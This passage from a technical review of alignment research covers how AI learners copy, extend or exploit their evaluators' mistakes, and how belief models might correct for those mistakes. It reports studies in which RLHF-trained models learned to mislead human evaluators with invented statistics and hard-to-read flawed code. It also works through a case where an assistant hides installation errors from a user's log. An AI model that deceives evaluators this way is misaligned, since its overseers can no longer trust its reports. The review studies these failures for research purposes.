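On the other hand, the breaker may combine all nine features and make each as extreme as necessary, while a real predictor might have none of them to that degree. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that a system will represent only atoms where people see solid objects, although they worry about messier differences. The game also treats a method that fails in one world in a million the same as one that fails in half of them, a difference that would matter to a developer choosing between the two. The limit on computation excludes methods that a cautious developer might be willing to use, such as running AI assistants for ten times as long to bring people up to date.

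Christiano and colleagues would use several of the penalties, despite the counterexamples, if they were given a powerful system with little time to prepare. They would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering. They reason that a reporter that goes wrong will probably repeat the reassuring human belief, so an alarm from even a minority of reporters deserves attention. This stops working if training rewards reporters for alarming answers or for disagreeing with each other. They think the approach could plausibly work for a predictor that only does inference, but would almost certainly fail for large models that learn or plan internally.

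With more time, they would also test the methods on weaker teachers. Researchers can train a reporter on labels from someone who lacks certain information, then have better-informed people grade its answers. In the bridge example, one engineer would label pictures taken from the riverbank, and a second engineer with the diver's findings would check whether the reporter mentioned the cracks.

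## Experiments on whether models copy their teachers' errors

Researchers have run experiments of this kind on language models, usually with a smaller model in place of the uninformed engineer. The experiments measure three kinds of behaviour that are easy to confuse. Suppose the engineer labels 10,000 bridges and wrongly marks 200 cracked ones as sound. A learner *copies* her mistakes if it repeats her labels for those 200 bridges. It *extends* them if it also labels a new bridge with the same kind of crack as sound. It *exploits* them if it builds bridges with cracks she can't see, because she rates those bridges highly.

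None of these implies the others. A network that memorises the 200 labels copies the mistakes without extending them. A system that only sorts bridges can extend the mistakes, but it can't exploit them because it doesn't choose designs. A system can also learn to exploit a mistake by trial and error without being able to predict the engineer's answers in general.

### A small model teaching a large one

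Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced a design that several later studies adopted:

1. They took a small language model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on correct labels for a task. This model was the teacher.
2. The teacher labelled new examples and got some of them wrong.
3. They fine-tuned a larger model, the learner, on the teacher's labels.
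4. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do the task.

They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (learner's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the learner 70 percent, and the copy trained on correct labels 80 percent, the PGR is 0.5. A learner that imitated its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

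The models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. Learners almost always did better than their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the PGR of the largest learners was often above 0.5. It was close to 0 on chess puzzles with the smallest teachers, and usually about 0.1 for predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer.

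A learner can be more accurate than its teacher and still share most of the teacher's mistakes, so Burns and colleagues also measured how often the two gave the same answer to test questions. This agreement rate was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is possible only if the two share mistakes. Suppose the teacher is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the learner gives the same answer as the teacher on 85. At most 70 of those shared answers are correct, so at least 15 are shared mistakes. If the learner is right on 75 questions, they share exactly 20 mistakes, or two thirds of the teacher's 30.

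The test questions were not in the learner's training data, so this is evidence that the learner was extending its teacher's mistakes rather than copying them. Also, when the teacher was much smaller than the learner, the learner's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. The learner was probably picking up a pattern in the teacher's mistakes, since it could not yet have memorised examples through repetition. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but identifying that moment requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues add that with unlimited data, a learner trained simply to match the labels should end up imitating its teacher perfectly.

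Two of their other results count against the worry that better learners will model their teachers more closely. Larger learners agreed with the teacher's mistakes less often than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues also added a term to the training objective that strengthens the learner's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest learner, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, mainly by reducing shared mistakes. In a few cases, the learner agreed with the correct answers more often than with its teacher.

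Later work has tried to improve the labels as well. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found that filtering out wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, so the learner does badly on hard ones. Their two-stage method improves both the labels and the questions. On two mathematics benchmarks, it brought some models to a PGR of 1.

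### Mistakes that are easy to predict

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic. Large language models learn from human writing, and future ones will probably be very good at predicting what people will say. The learners in these experiments had no comparable training in predicting what small language models will say.

In an extreme test, every question included a sentence that gave away the teacher's answer, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The learner could then imitate its teacher by reading one word. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although the term still helped on several tasks.

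A milder test used simple classifiers that answered science questions from the internal features of a language model. The teacher could use only some of the features and the learner could use all of them, so the learner could reproduce the teacher's answers exactly. The learner did little better than its teacher. When Burns and colleagues instead reversed correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the teacher's, the learner was much more accurate than its labels. They then added random mistakes to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features. The learner filtered out the random mistakes but kept the teacher's systematic ones, so its accuracy came close to that of the teacher without the added mistakes.

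The description-length argument predicts this pattern, since only predictable mistakes favour a model of the teacher. The number of mistakes in the labels is therefore a poor guide to how many the learner will copy. In a further test on language tasks, Burns and colleagues kept the error rate the same and changed which labels were wrong. When the wrong labels were on the longest questions, the learner copied the mistakes much faster than it copied a real teacher's.

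Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result about squared error for learners whose predictions are weighted sums of their training labels, as in ordinary linear regression. Such a learner inherits the part of a teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two groups of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the learner's squared error is 3 after training on one group and 6 after training on the other.

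Li and Cai also show that no amount of unlabelled data is enough to determine whether training on a given teacher will help. They construct two cases with identical teacher answers and identical trained learners, but different correct answers. The learner is more accurate than its teacher in one case and less accurate in the other. Telling the cases apart requires some correct labels, though often not many. The bridge system's designers would therefore have to send a diver to at least a few of the piers.

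Other theoretical work helps explain why learners can do better than their teachers. In one mechanism described in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025), the learner picks up the easy features of a task from the teacher and supplies the hard ones from its own earlier training. That helps only if the earlier training was accurate. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) considers a learner whose starting point and teacher are both biased, and finds that combining information from the two generally doesn't lead to the truth.

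### A wrong answer from a model that represents the right one

A model that gives its teacher's wrong answer may still represent the right one internally. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training models to make mistakes on purpose. Eight language models were each fine-tuned on 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training label was correct if the question contained the name "Alice" and followed a simple false rule if it contained "Bob". For example, under Bob's rules, a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and a sum is correct if its first digit is one too high.

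Mallen and colleagues then trained *probes*, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether a statement is true. They trained the probes on Alice's questions, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to track either one. This is the ambiguity between the direct translator and the human simulator. They then tested the probes on Bob's questions, where the correct answer and the model's output differ, so the results can show which one a probe tracks.

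Most probes tracked the truth. In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best method scored 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's labels scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions, so the best method closed about 75 percent of the gap between those two scores. Without the increase in difficulty, it closed 89 percent.

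Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but some in the later layers followed the model's output and so repeated Bob's mistakes. Somebody who could check only Alice's questions would not notice the difference. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer whose probe is nearly as accurate as the best one on questions that people can check.

This setting is easier than the one Christiano and colleagues worry about. Fine-tuning taught each model both the correct answers and Bob's, and a name in the question indicated which to give. In several of the question sets, the model was asked what Bob thinks, so his false answer was the right reply. The experiment shows that a model can represent both the truth and a person's mistakes, but it did not test a model trained only on the mistaken person's labels.

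One of Burns and colleagues' experiments comes closer to that case. They fine-tuned learners on a teacher's flawed labels, then trained a probe on the learners using correct labels. The probe was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a probe on the same models before fine-tuning. Training on flawed labels made the correct answers easier for a probe to extract, even though the learners' own answers were less accurate than the probe's. The designers would still need correct labels to train such a probe.

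Later studies of hidden knowledge have mostly looked at models that withhold something. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word both by questioning the model and examining its internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows. A model that keeps a secret is different from one that has learned an engineer's mistakes as the correct answers, so a method that works on the first may not work on the second.

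### Training without a teacher's labels

Designers could also leave out the flawed labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model, one that has learned only to predict text, produce its own labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels with a high value of

α × (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions),

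where α is a weight. Two different answers to the same sum can't both be correct, for example, so labelling both "true" counts as a contradiction. The search starts from about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the result.

| Task | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with human labels | Accuracy with ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
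| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | – | 79.7% |

The blog posts are the clearest case of a model outperforming its teachers. Five people who tried the task were right 60 percent of the time on the test posts and 53.8 percent of the time on the training posts. Prompting the model with their labels gave much worse results than ICM. ICM's advantage on helpful replies is harder to interpret, because the "correct" answer there was the majority vote of four people, while each human training label came from one person. ICM may have avoided individual labellers' mistakes, but the test can't detect mistakes that most people share.

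Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with correct labels that they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. The model did better with ICM's labels. This need not contradict the finding that random mistakes do the least harm, because the mistakes in ICM's labels are the model's own. They don't conflict with what the model already represents as true, and neither do the engineer's mistakes about cracks that the learner also can't detect.

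They tested ICM on a larger scale by training a version of the assistant Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model based on ICM's labels. It scored about the same overall as a version trained with human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and programming. Another model did the scoring, so the scores don't directly measure how many human errors either version learned.

ICM can only find a concept that already stands out to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined good poems as those that mention the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) attributes the method's success to favouring answers that are jointly likely under the pretrained model. True answers fit together well, but the answers of a person with consistent false beliefs might too.

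Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods of this kind, including one similar to ICM that needs less compute, on data with a distracting feature. In one task, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. The prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Accuracy fell because the methods partly sorted the solutions by the character's opinion. In another task, the model had to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but most methods sorted them by political leaning.

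They also tried training probes on correct labels for an easy task, such as comparing two numbers, hoping the probes would generalize to harder tasks. No method was reliable, and combining methods helped only partly. Leaving out the teacher's labels removes one reason for a learner to model the teacher, but the learner can still learn to predict what somebody believes if that is more salient than the truth.

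### Learning what evaluators miss

So far the learners have only classified examples. Studying exploitation requires a learner that produces something and a teacher who judges it. In an earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a chatbot to produce answers that people rate highly. They then checked how well people could judge the answers.

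In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. A second model, trained to predict how people judge either arguments like these or chatbot replies in general, provided the reward. In the second task, the model wrote a program and was rewarded if the program passed the two simplest available tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

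The evaluators were 35 people for the passages and 10 students with programming experience for the code. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more if they judged correctly. They did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training | Change in overall approval |
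|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues counted accepted mistakes only on problems the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators used the full three minutes on passages in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't being careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct outputs instead, correctness improved, and the models' remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

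On the passages, the trained models invented statistics, quoted selectively and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. This is tampering, because an evaluator who accepts an answer based on an invented statistic has been misled by the learner. The failure on the programming task was closer to teacher error. After training, incorrect programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while incorrect programs from before training usually failed the first one. An evaluator who tries only simple inputs would accept such a program whoever had written it. But the trained models made this weakness worse by writing code that was harder to read, which left evaluators more dependent on their tests.

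The experiment shows that a learner can find what evaluators miss, but not that it does so by modeling the evaluators. Wen and colleagues suggest that the models may learn to predict which tests people will write. The results could also arise without such predictions, because training rewarded programs that handled two simple inputs, and such programs tend to pass other simple tests too.

They also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF models. A similar method had scored an almost perfect 0.993, on the scale that Mallen and colleagues used, at catching models that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Their probe's training questions were about whether the assistant was helpful, not whether a program was correct, so this did not repeat Mallen and colleagues' test. The result is still a reason for caution about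 detection methods that have worked only on models with deliberately planted faults.

The models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the evaluators worked under time pressure. More time, more expertise or a different form of feedback might reduce the effect. The study also does not track individual mistakes from training to use, so it provides little evidence about whether models copy or extend them.

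### Small models and people as teachers

Most of the evidence on whether learners extend their teachers' mistakes comes from teachers that are small language models. Their mistakes might be harder for a learner to predict than people's because, as Burns and colleagues point out, a large model has read a great deal of human writing. They might also be easier to predict, because a teacher and learner trained on similar text may have trouble with the same questions, while a tired person can make a slip that follows no pattern. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studies this kind of similarity in 12 teacher-learner pairs on 15 tasks. According to Li and Cai, this work indicates that a learner's gains depend on how well its knowledge complements the teacher's, not only on the teacher's accuracy.

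Data can partly settle how predictable people's mistakes are. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical model that divides variation in human labels into parts due to the item, the person labelling it and the circumstances. A learner that sees only the item can predict the mistakes most people make about it. It can predict a person's habitual mistakes if it also knows who gave the label, or if everyone has the same habits. It can't predict a lapse that the same person would not repeat the next day. The engineer's mistakes are of the most predictable kind, because she misses every crack below the waterline.

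Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results with human teachers who know less than the model, such as third-graders. They also point out that their learners may have seen the correct answers in their original training data, which would make those answers easier to bring out. An experiment with images avoids this problem by using a learner that had never seen labels. Burns and colleagues trained a classifier on this network's features, using labels from an older network that was right 56.6 percent of the time. The classifier was right 64.2 percent of the time, compared with 74.9 percent when trained on the same features with correct labels. Learners can therefore improve on a teacher without having seen the answers, but the teacher in this experiment was again a machine.

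The experiments also provide little evidence about counterfactual questions. Their teachers judged a sentence, an argument or a program in front of them, and none had to say how it would judge a situation it was not in. ReQueST asked people about imagined situations, but it measured safety and performance rather than learned mistakes. In REALab and MONA, the approval came from programs and models instead of people. To test the engineer's case directly, researchers could show her descriptions of bridges that leave out the cracks, use her answers to train a learner that can detect the cracks, and then check the learner's answers on new bridges against a diver's reports. If the learner could also design bridges, they could use the same kind of reports to check whether it had begun to choose designs with cracks that her descriptions leave out.

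## Modelling the teacher's beliefs to correct for its errors

When the engineer approves a bridge whose pier is cracked below the waterline, she believes the bridge is sound. Her answer is wrong about the pier, but it is good evidence about what she wants. Designers who know that she can't see underwater could treat her approval as applying to the sound bridge she had in mind instead of the cracked one. To do this, they need a *belief model*, an explicit account of what the teacher believes, given what she can observe.

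### Judging an assistant by its log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what RLHF does when evaluators see only part of what happened. In their main example, an AI assistant installs the driver for a graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The user judges the work from a log. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a failed installation doesn't appear in the log.

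Suppose the driver is worth 1 to the user and a working copy of CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt costs 5, or 6 if the assistant hides it. A log that mentions only the driver could mean that the assistant stopped there, for a total of 1, or that it hid a failure, for a total of −5. If the user gives the second explanation a probability of h, the log looks to her as though it is worth

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−5) = 1 − 6h.

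RLHF favours whatever looks best to the user. The table compares two cases. In the first, the user is trusting (h = 0.5) and CUDA installs successfully half the time. In the second, the user is suspicious (h = 0.9) and CUDA installs successfully 10 percent of the time.

| After installing the driver, the assistant | True value, trusting user | How it looks to her | True value, suspicious user | How it looks to her |
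|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

For the trusting user, logging errors is actually best, but hiding them looks better to her, and she overestimates the value of hiding them by 1.5 on average. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when the learner's policy looks better to the user than the best policy does and also makes her overestimate the outcome by more on average.

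With the suspicious user, the assistant should stop after installing the driver, but the user would probably take the short log for a hidden failure and undervalue the outcome by 5.4. RLHF therefore favours trying to install CUDA and logging the likely failure, which at least proves that the assistant hid nothing. This is *overjustification*, in which the learner's policy reduces the average amount by which the user underestimates the outcome but makes the outcome itself worse.

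More suspicion helps in the first case, because RLHF favours logging errors, as the user wants, once h exceeds 5/6. But if CUDA's chance of working is above zero and below one in three, no level of suspicion makes RLHF choose to stop. Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF favours a policy over the truly best one, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

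In Daniel Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, illustrated both failures with memories of cleaning the house as a child. Deceptive inflation was sweeping dirt under the couch, and overjustification was carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents, who were trying to watch television, would see him working. He added that the definitions don't require the learner to model the evaluator. Filan remarked that designers who are worried about what their system is doing might welcome overjustification, because it keeps them informed.

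Deceptive inflation can come from teacher error alone, without tampering such as hiding error messages. In a second example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and should then try to install NumPy, an add-on. The log records nothing about NumPy if the installation succeeds or if the assistant never tries it. Suppose the user is 90 percent sure that the lack of a record means success. With the paper's values and an even chance of success, trying is worth 3 but looks worth 2.75 to the user, while skipping NumPy is worth 1 but looks worth 5.5. RLHF favours skipping it, although the log is accurate and the assistant has hidden nothing.

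Both users go wrong because they don't know how the assistant behaves. Lang and colleagues show that if a user knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, its work would look as good to her on average as it was. She would know, for instance, that an assistant that always hides errors has failed whenever the log doesn't mention CUDA. They consider such a user unrealistic.

### Reading answers through the user's beliefs

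Lang and colleagues next suppose that the designers know the user's beliefs exactly. Let B(s | o) be the probability she gives to a course of events s after observing o, and let G(s) be the true value of s. The value she expects is

V(o) = Σ over s of B(s | o) · G(s).

The teacher prefers o to another observation o′ with probability σ(β[V(o) − V(o′)]), where σ converts any number into a probability and β measures how consistently she chooses what she expects to be better. Standard RLHF fits G to her choices as though she had seen s itself, whereas the corrected method fits G so that its expected values V explain those choices.

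Lang and colleagues tried both methods on a simulated user in four cases, the two CUDA cases above and two with NumPy. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, and the corrected method found it in three cases. With the trusting CUDA user, the corrected method still hid errors, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant has switched off error messages. If the user considers the two kinds of success equally likely, her choices reveal only the average of their values. Both are actually worth 11, but she would make the same choices if success with messages on were worth 1 and success with them off were worth 21. A learner that adopted those values would switch the messages off. The suspicious CUDA user's choices are ambiguous in the same way, and Lang and colleagues attribute the corrected method's success there to luck.

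### Features instead of histories

No user has a probability in mind for every possible course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider it more realistic that people think in *features*, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought that a simulated robot hand was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of it. If the designers know that the evaluators believed this, they can interpret any praise as praise for grasping the ball.

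Let λᵢ(ξ) be how strongly feature i is present in some behaviour ξ, and let εᵢ(o) be how strongly the evaluator believes it is present after observing o. If wᵢ is the value she puts on the feature, then

- the true value of the behaviour is G(ξ) = Σ λᵢ(ξ) wᵢ;
- the score she gives is F(o) = Σ εᵢ(o) wᵢ.

Both equations contain the same values w. The designers know λ and ε, so they can collect her scores, solve the second equation for w, and substitute the result into the first.

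One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns a code reviewer. Suppose she values a security vulnerability at −8, a syntax error at −2, simplicity at 1 and validity at 3, and the designers don't know these numbers. The table lists the feature strengths she believes each piece of code has, and the resulting score.

| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
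| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Code D contains a vulnerability that the teacher missed, so its true value is −8 + 3 = −5. From her scores, the designers can work out that validity is worth 3 (from D), a syntax error −2 (from A) and simplicity 1 (from B). They learn nothing about the value of a vulnerability, because she never believed she was looking at one. A value of −8 fits her scores, but so does +8, which would make the learner add vulnerabilities on purpose.

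Designers who wrongly assumed that she had noticed the vulnerability in D would falsely conclude that she doesn't care about security. They could still infer from A and C that she assigns −2 to a syntax error and 3 to validity. Her score of 3 for D would then imply that she assigns 0 to a vulnerability.

A fifth piece of code, E, has a vulnerability that she does notice. She believes its features are (1, 0, 0, 1) and gives it −5. A vulnerability must then be worth −8, so the designers can correct her score for D from 3 to −5 even if she never discovers her mistake.

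### When the ambiguity disappears

Lang and Forré define the *ambiguity* as the set of changes to the true values G that don't show up in the evaluator's scores. It contains the effect on G of every change to w that leaves all her scores the same. With only A to D, there is ambiguity because changing the value of a vulnerability doesn't affect her scores but does change the true value of D. They call a belief model with no ambiguity *complete*.

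Their Theorem 2.11 gives a condition that guarantees completeness: the features of every possible behaviour must be a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator believes she has observed. If

λ(ξ) = Σ over o of z(o) · ε(o)

for some weights z(o), then G(ξ) = Σ z(o) · F(o), so her scores determine the true value. For example, code that is simple and valid but has a vulnerability has features (1, 0, 1, 1). These equal her beliefs about E plus those about B minus those about D. Its value is therefore −5 + 4 − 3 = −4, which agrees with −8 + 1 + 3, although she never saw this code.

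If the designers know nothing about w beforehand, the condition is also necessary. If they already know something about w, they may need fewer scores. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, the designers are learning a child's taste in stories and already know that the child's value for scariness is exactly the opposite of its value for moral lessons, so three stories are enough to determine the values of four features.

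Completeness requires the engineer to believe at least sometimes that a bridge is cracked, though she doesn't have to be right about every bridge. If she judges only bridges that look sound from the bank, her answers can't reveal how much she dislikes cracks. The designers could show her a crack above the waterline or describe one in an imagined bridge. Lang and Forré allow the observations to be simulations designed to find out what she thinks of specific situations, so questions about imagined worlds can produce beliefs that ordinary inspections never do.

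### Borrowing beliefs from a foundation model

Nobody has a list of all the features a person cares about, or of what she believes about each. Lang and Forré show that the designers can instead use a substitute that *covers* the true belief model, meaning that it can represent every combination of true values and scores that the true model can. The substitute may be more ambiguous than the true model, but if it is complete, it leads to the correct G.

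They propose building one from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data:

1. Feed the network a full record of the behaviour, and treat its internal activity as the features that are really present.
2. Make a second version whose activity represents what the evaluator would believe from what she saw.
3. Learn weights that predict her scores from the second version's activity.
4. Apply the same weights to the first version's activity, and use the result as the reward.

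For this to work, a single linear formula must translate the activity of both versions into the evaluator's features. The formula has to exist, but nobody has to find it, which is an advantage over training a direct translator to put the network's knowledge into human terms. As evidence that such formulas may exist, Lang and Forré cite research on sparse autoencoders, which extract human-interpretable features from a network's activity.

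They consider the second step the most speculative part and suggest three ways to do it. The designers could give the same network only what the evaluator saw, which works if she would understand that information as well as the network does. They could instead instruct the network to think like a typical human evaluator, but this may change its output without changing its internal activity, since researchers have sometimes been able to read the truth from a model's activity while its output was false. Finally, the designers could use a copy of the network saved earlier in training, hoping that it has the same blind spots as a person.

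Even with a faithful second version, the weights could end up on the wrong feature. Suppose the network represents both "the pier is cracked" and "an observer on the bank would see a crack". If the engineer only ever judges pictures taken from the bank, she believes both or neither, so the second version's activity is (1, 1) or (0, 0). Her scores then determine only the sum of the two weights. All of the weight could fall on the second feature, in which case the learner would ignore a hidden crack, whose features are (1, 0). The designers can detect this problem with Theorem 2.11, because no weighted sum of (1, 1) and (0, 0) equals (1, 0). They could fix it by telling the engineer about an imagined crack that nobody can see from the bank and asking her to judge that bridge.

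Lang and Forré did not test any of this, and they describe the proposal as preliminary. They suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose beliefs are known, so that researchers can calculate the ambiguity beforehand and compare it with what a learner gets wrong.

### Why the answers can't supply the belief model

The engineer's answers may not be enough for the learner to work out both her beliefs and her values. If she judges every bridge from the bank, for example, at least three explanations fit all her labels.

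| What she wants | How she judges |
|---|---|
| Sound piers | She misses cracks below the waterline |
| Piers that look sound from the bank | She makes no mistakes |
| Piers that look cracked from the bank | She always chooses the opposite of what she wants |

More labels of the same kind won't distinguish between the two explanations. Describing a hidden crack to the teacher would rule out the second explanation as it stands, but not a version in which she wants whatever she would call "sound", as in the teacher-model hypothesis. That version may also look simpler than the first explanation.

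Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general result about such cases in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as showing that many combinations of a reward function and a way of turning rewards into behaviour explain the same behaviour, and that a preference for simple explanations is not generally enough to identify the true combination. The mirror-image worlds in Everitt and colleagues' No Free Lunch theorem are a related case, with a corruption function in place of an irrational person.

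This is consistent with Theorem 2.11, which assumes that the designers know the belief model before they interpret any scores. If they didn't, the reviewer's score of −5 for E could also mean that she overlooked the vulnerability and thought she saw four syntax errors, since 3 − 4 × 2 = −5, and the value of a vulnerability would again be unknown. Lang and Forré point out that a trivial belief model can fit any combination of true values and scores. It has one feature, "goodness", and assumes that the evaluator believes an observation contains as much goodness as her score indicates. This model is useless in practice because the designers would already have to know the true values to write it down.

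To solve this, the designers need to learn something about the engineer from a source other than her ratings. They may know where she stood and how clear the water was. They could also ask her separately whether she thinks the pier is cracked, and use her reply as a measure of her belief. Lang and colleagues mention combining many easily obtained judgements based on partial information with a few that are harder to obtain, based on full information. Each of these methods requires an assumption that the ratings can't confirm, such as that she reports her beliefs accurately, or that she judges well once she has a diver's report.

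### Learning from people whose goals are known

Schwarzer and colleagues get the missing information from tasks whose rewards the designers already know. Suppose a person always points 10 centimetres to the left of the object she wants. A system that assumes she points accurately will fetch the wrong object. But if it has seen her point at many objects, and was told each time which one she wanted, it can learn to look 10 centimetres to the right of where she points, without a theory of why she misses.

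Their method, Supervised Reward Inference, trains on a collection of tasks. For each task, the data contain some recorded behaviour and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. One network, f, condenses the behaviour T into a code for the task. Another, g, takes this code and a state S, and predicts the reward there. Training minimises the average of

loss(g(S, f(T)), R(S)),

where R(S) is the true reward. The labelled states don't have to appear in the recorded behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues recommend choosing them to cover the situations the learner will meet later, when it acts on the predicted rewards.

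They prove that with enough data, and under standard assumptions, the predictions become as good as the behaviour allows. If a person behaves the same way whether she wants one object or another, for example, no method can tell from her behaviour which one she wants. In experiments, the method came close to the highest possible performance on an existing test of inferring rewards from flawed behaviour. It also did well on simulated robot tasks that involved reaching for a target or picking up and placing an object.

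The guarantee requires that somebody know the true rewards in the training tasks and that people behave in later tasks as they did in training. Designers can meet the first condition by assigning the goal, for example by telling a person to pick up the red cup. For the engineer, they would need bridges that a diver had inspected, because her own labels contain her mistakes. True rewards for what she wants from a bridge are harder to obtain, because designers can't choose her values for her.

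The second condition can fail when the system moves to bridges whose piers are too deep for any diver to reach. An engineer who has been right about most shallow piers may make different mistakes about deep ones, and the designers couldn't detect the change because they would have no true rewards for the deep piers.

### How wrong a belief model can be

Designers who write down a model of the engineer will get some of it wrong. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that assuming an incorrect model of human behaviour almost always leads to an incorrect reward function. For example, many methods assume that a person chooses better options more often than worse ones. Even with unlimited data, these methods lead to the right policy only if the person's most frequent choice is the best one. The engineer violates this assumption whenever she prefers an attractive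 bridge with a hidden crack to a plain, sound one.

An incorrect reward function may still be good enough to act on, so the size of the error matters. Schwarzer and colleagues also cite Hong and colleagues (2023), who showed that when actions vary continuously, as in steering, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward parameters.

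Lang and colleagues prove a more encouraging theorem for their own setting, which has finitely many states. If the true belief model leaves no ambiguity and the assumed one differs from it only slightly, the error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the error in the belief model. But the theorem covers only such errors and assumes that the rest of the account is right, including that the user's choices depend on the value she expects. The bound also becomes very loose when the true belief model is nearly ambiguous.

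Suppose the engineer values a crack at −8, and the designers want to infer this number from how much the prospect of a crack lowers her score.

| How strongly she believes in the crack | Drop in her score | Strength the designers assume | Value they infer for a crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (she sees it clearly) | 8 | 0.95 | −8.4 |
| 0.1 (a faint shadow in the water) | 0.8 | 0.05 | −16 |
| 0.1 (a faint shadow in the water) | 0.8 | 0.15 | −5.3 |

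The designers misjudge her belief by 0.05 in every row. This error changes the inferred value by about 5 percent for the crack she sees clearly, but can double it for the faint shadow. The designers would therefore estimate how much she minds a crack more reliably from a few bridges with cracks she certainly noticed than from many bridges where she only half suspected one.

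## Feedback on how feedback is interpreted

Designers who write a belief model in advance will get some of it wrong. Demski suggests that the engineer should also be able to correct how the learner interprets her answers. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), he describes what a learner would need for this. *Normativity* is his term for correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should".

### No perfect feedback

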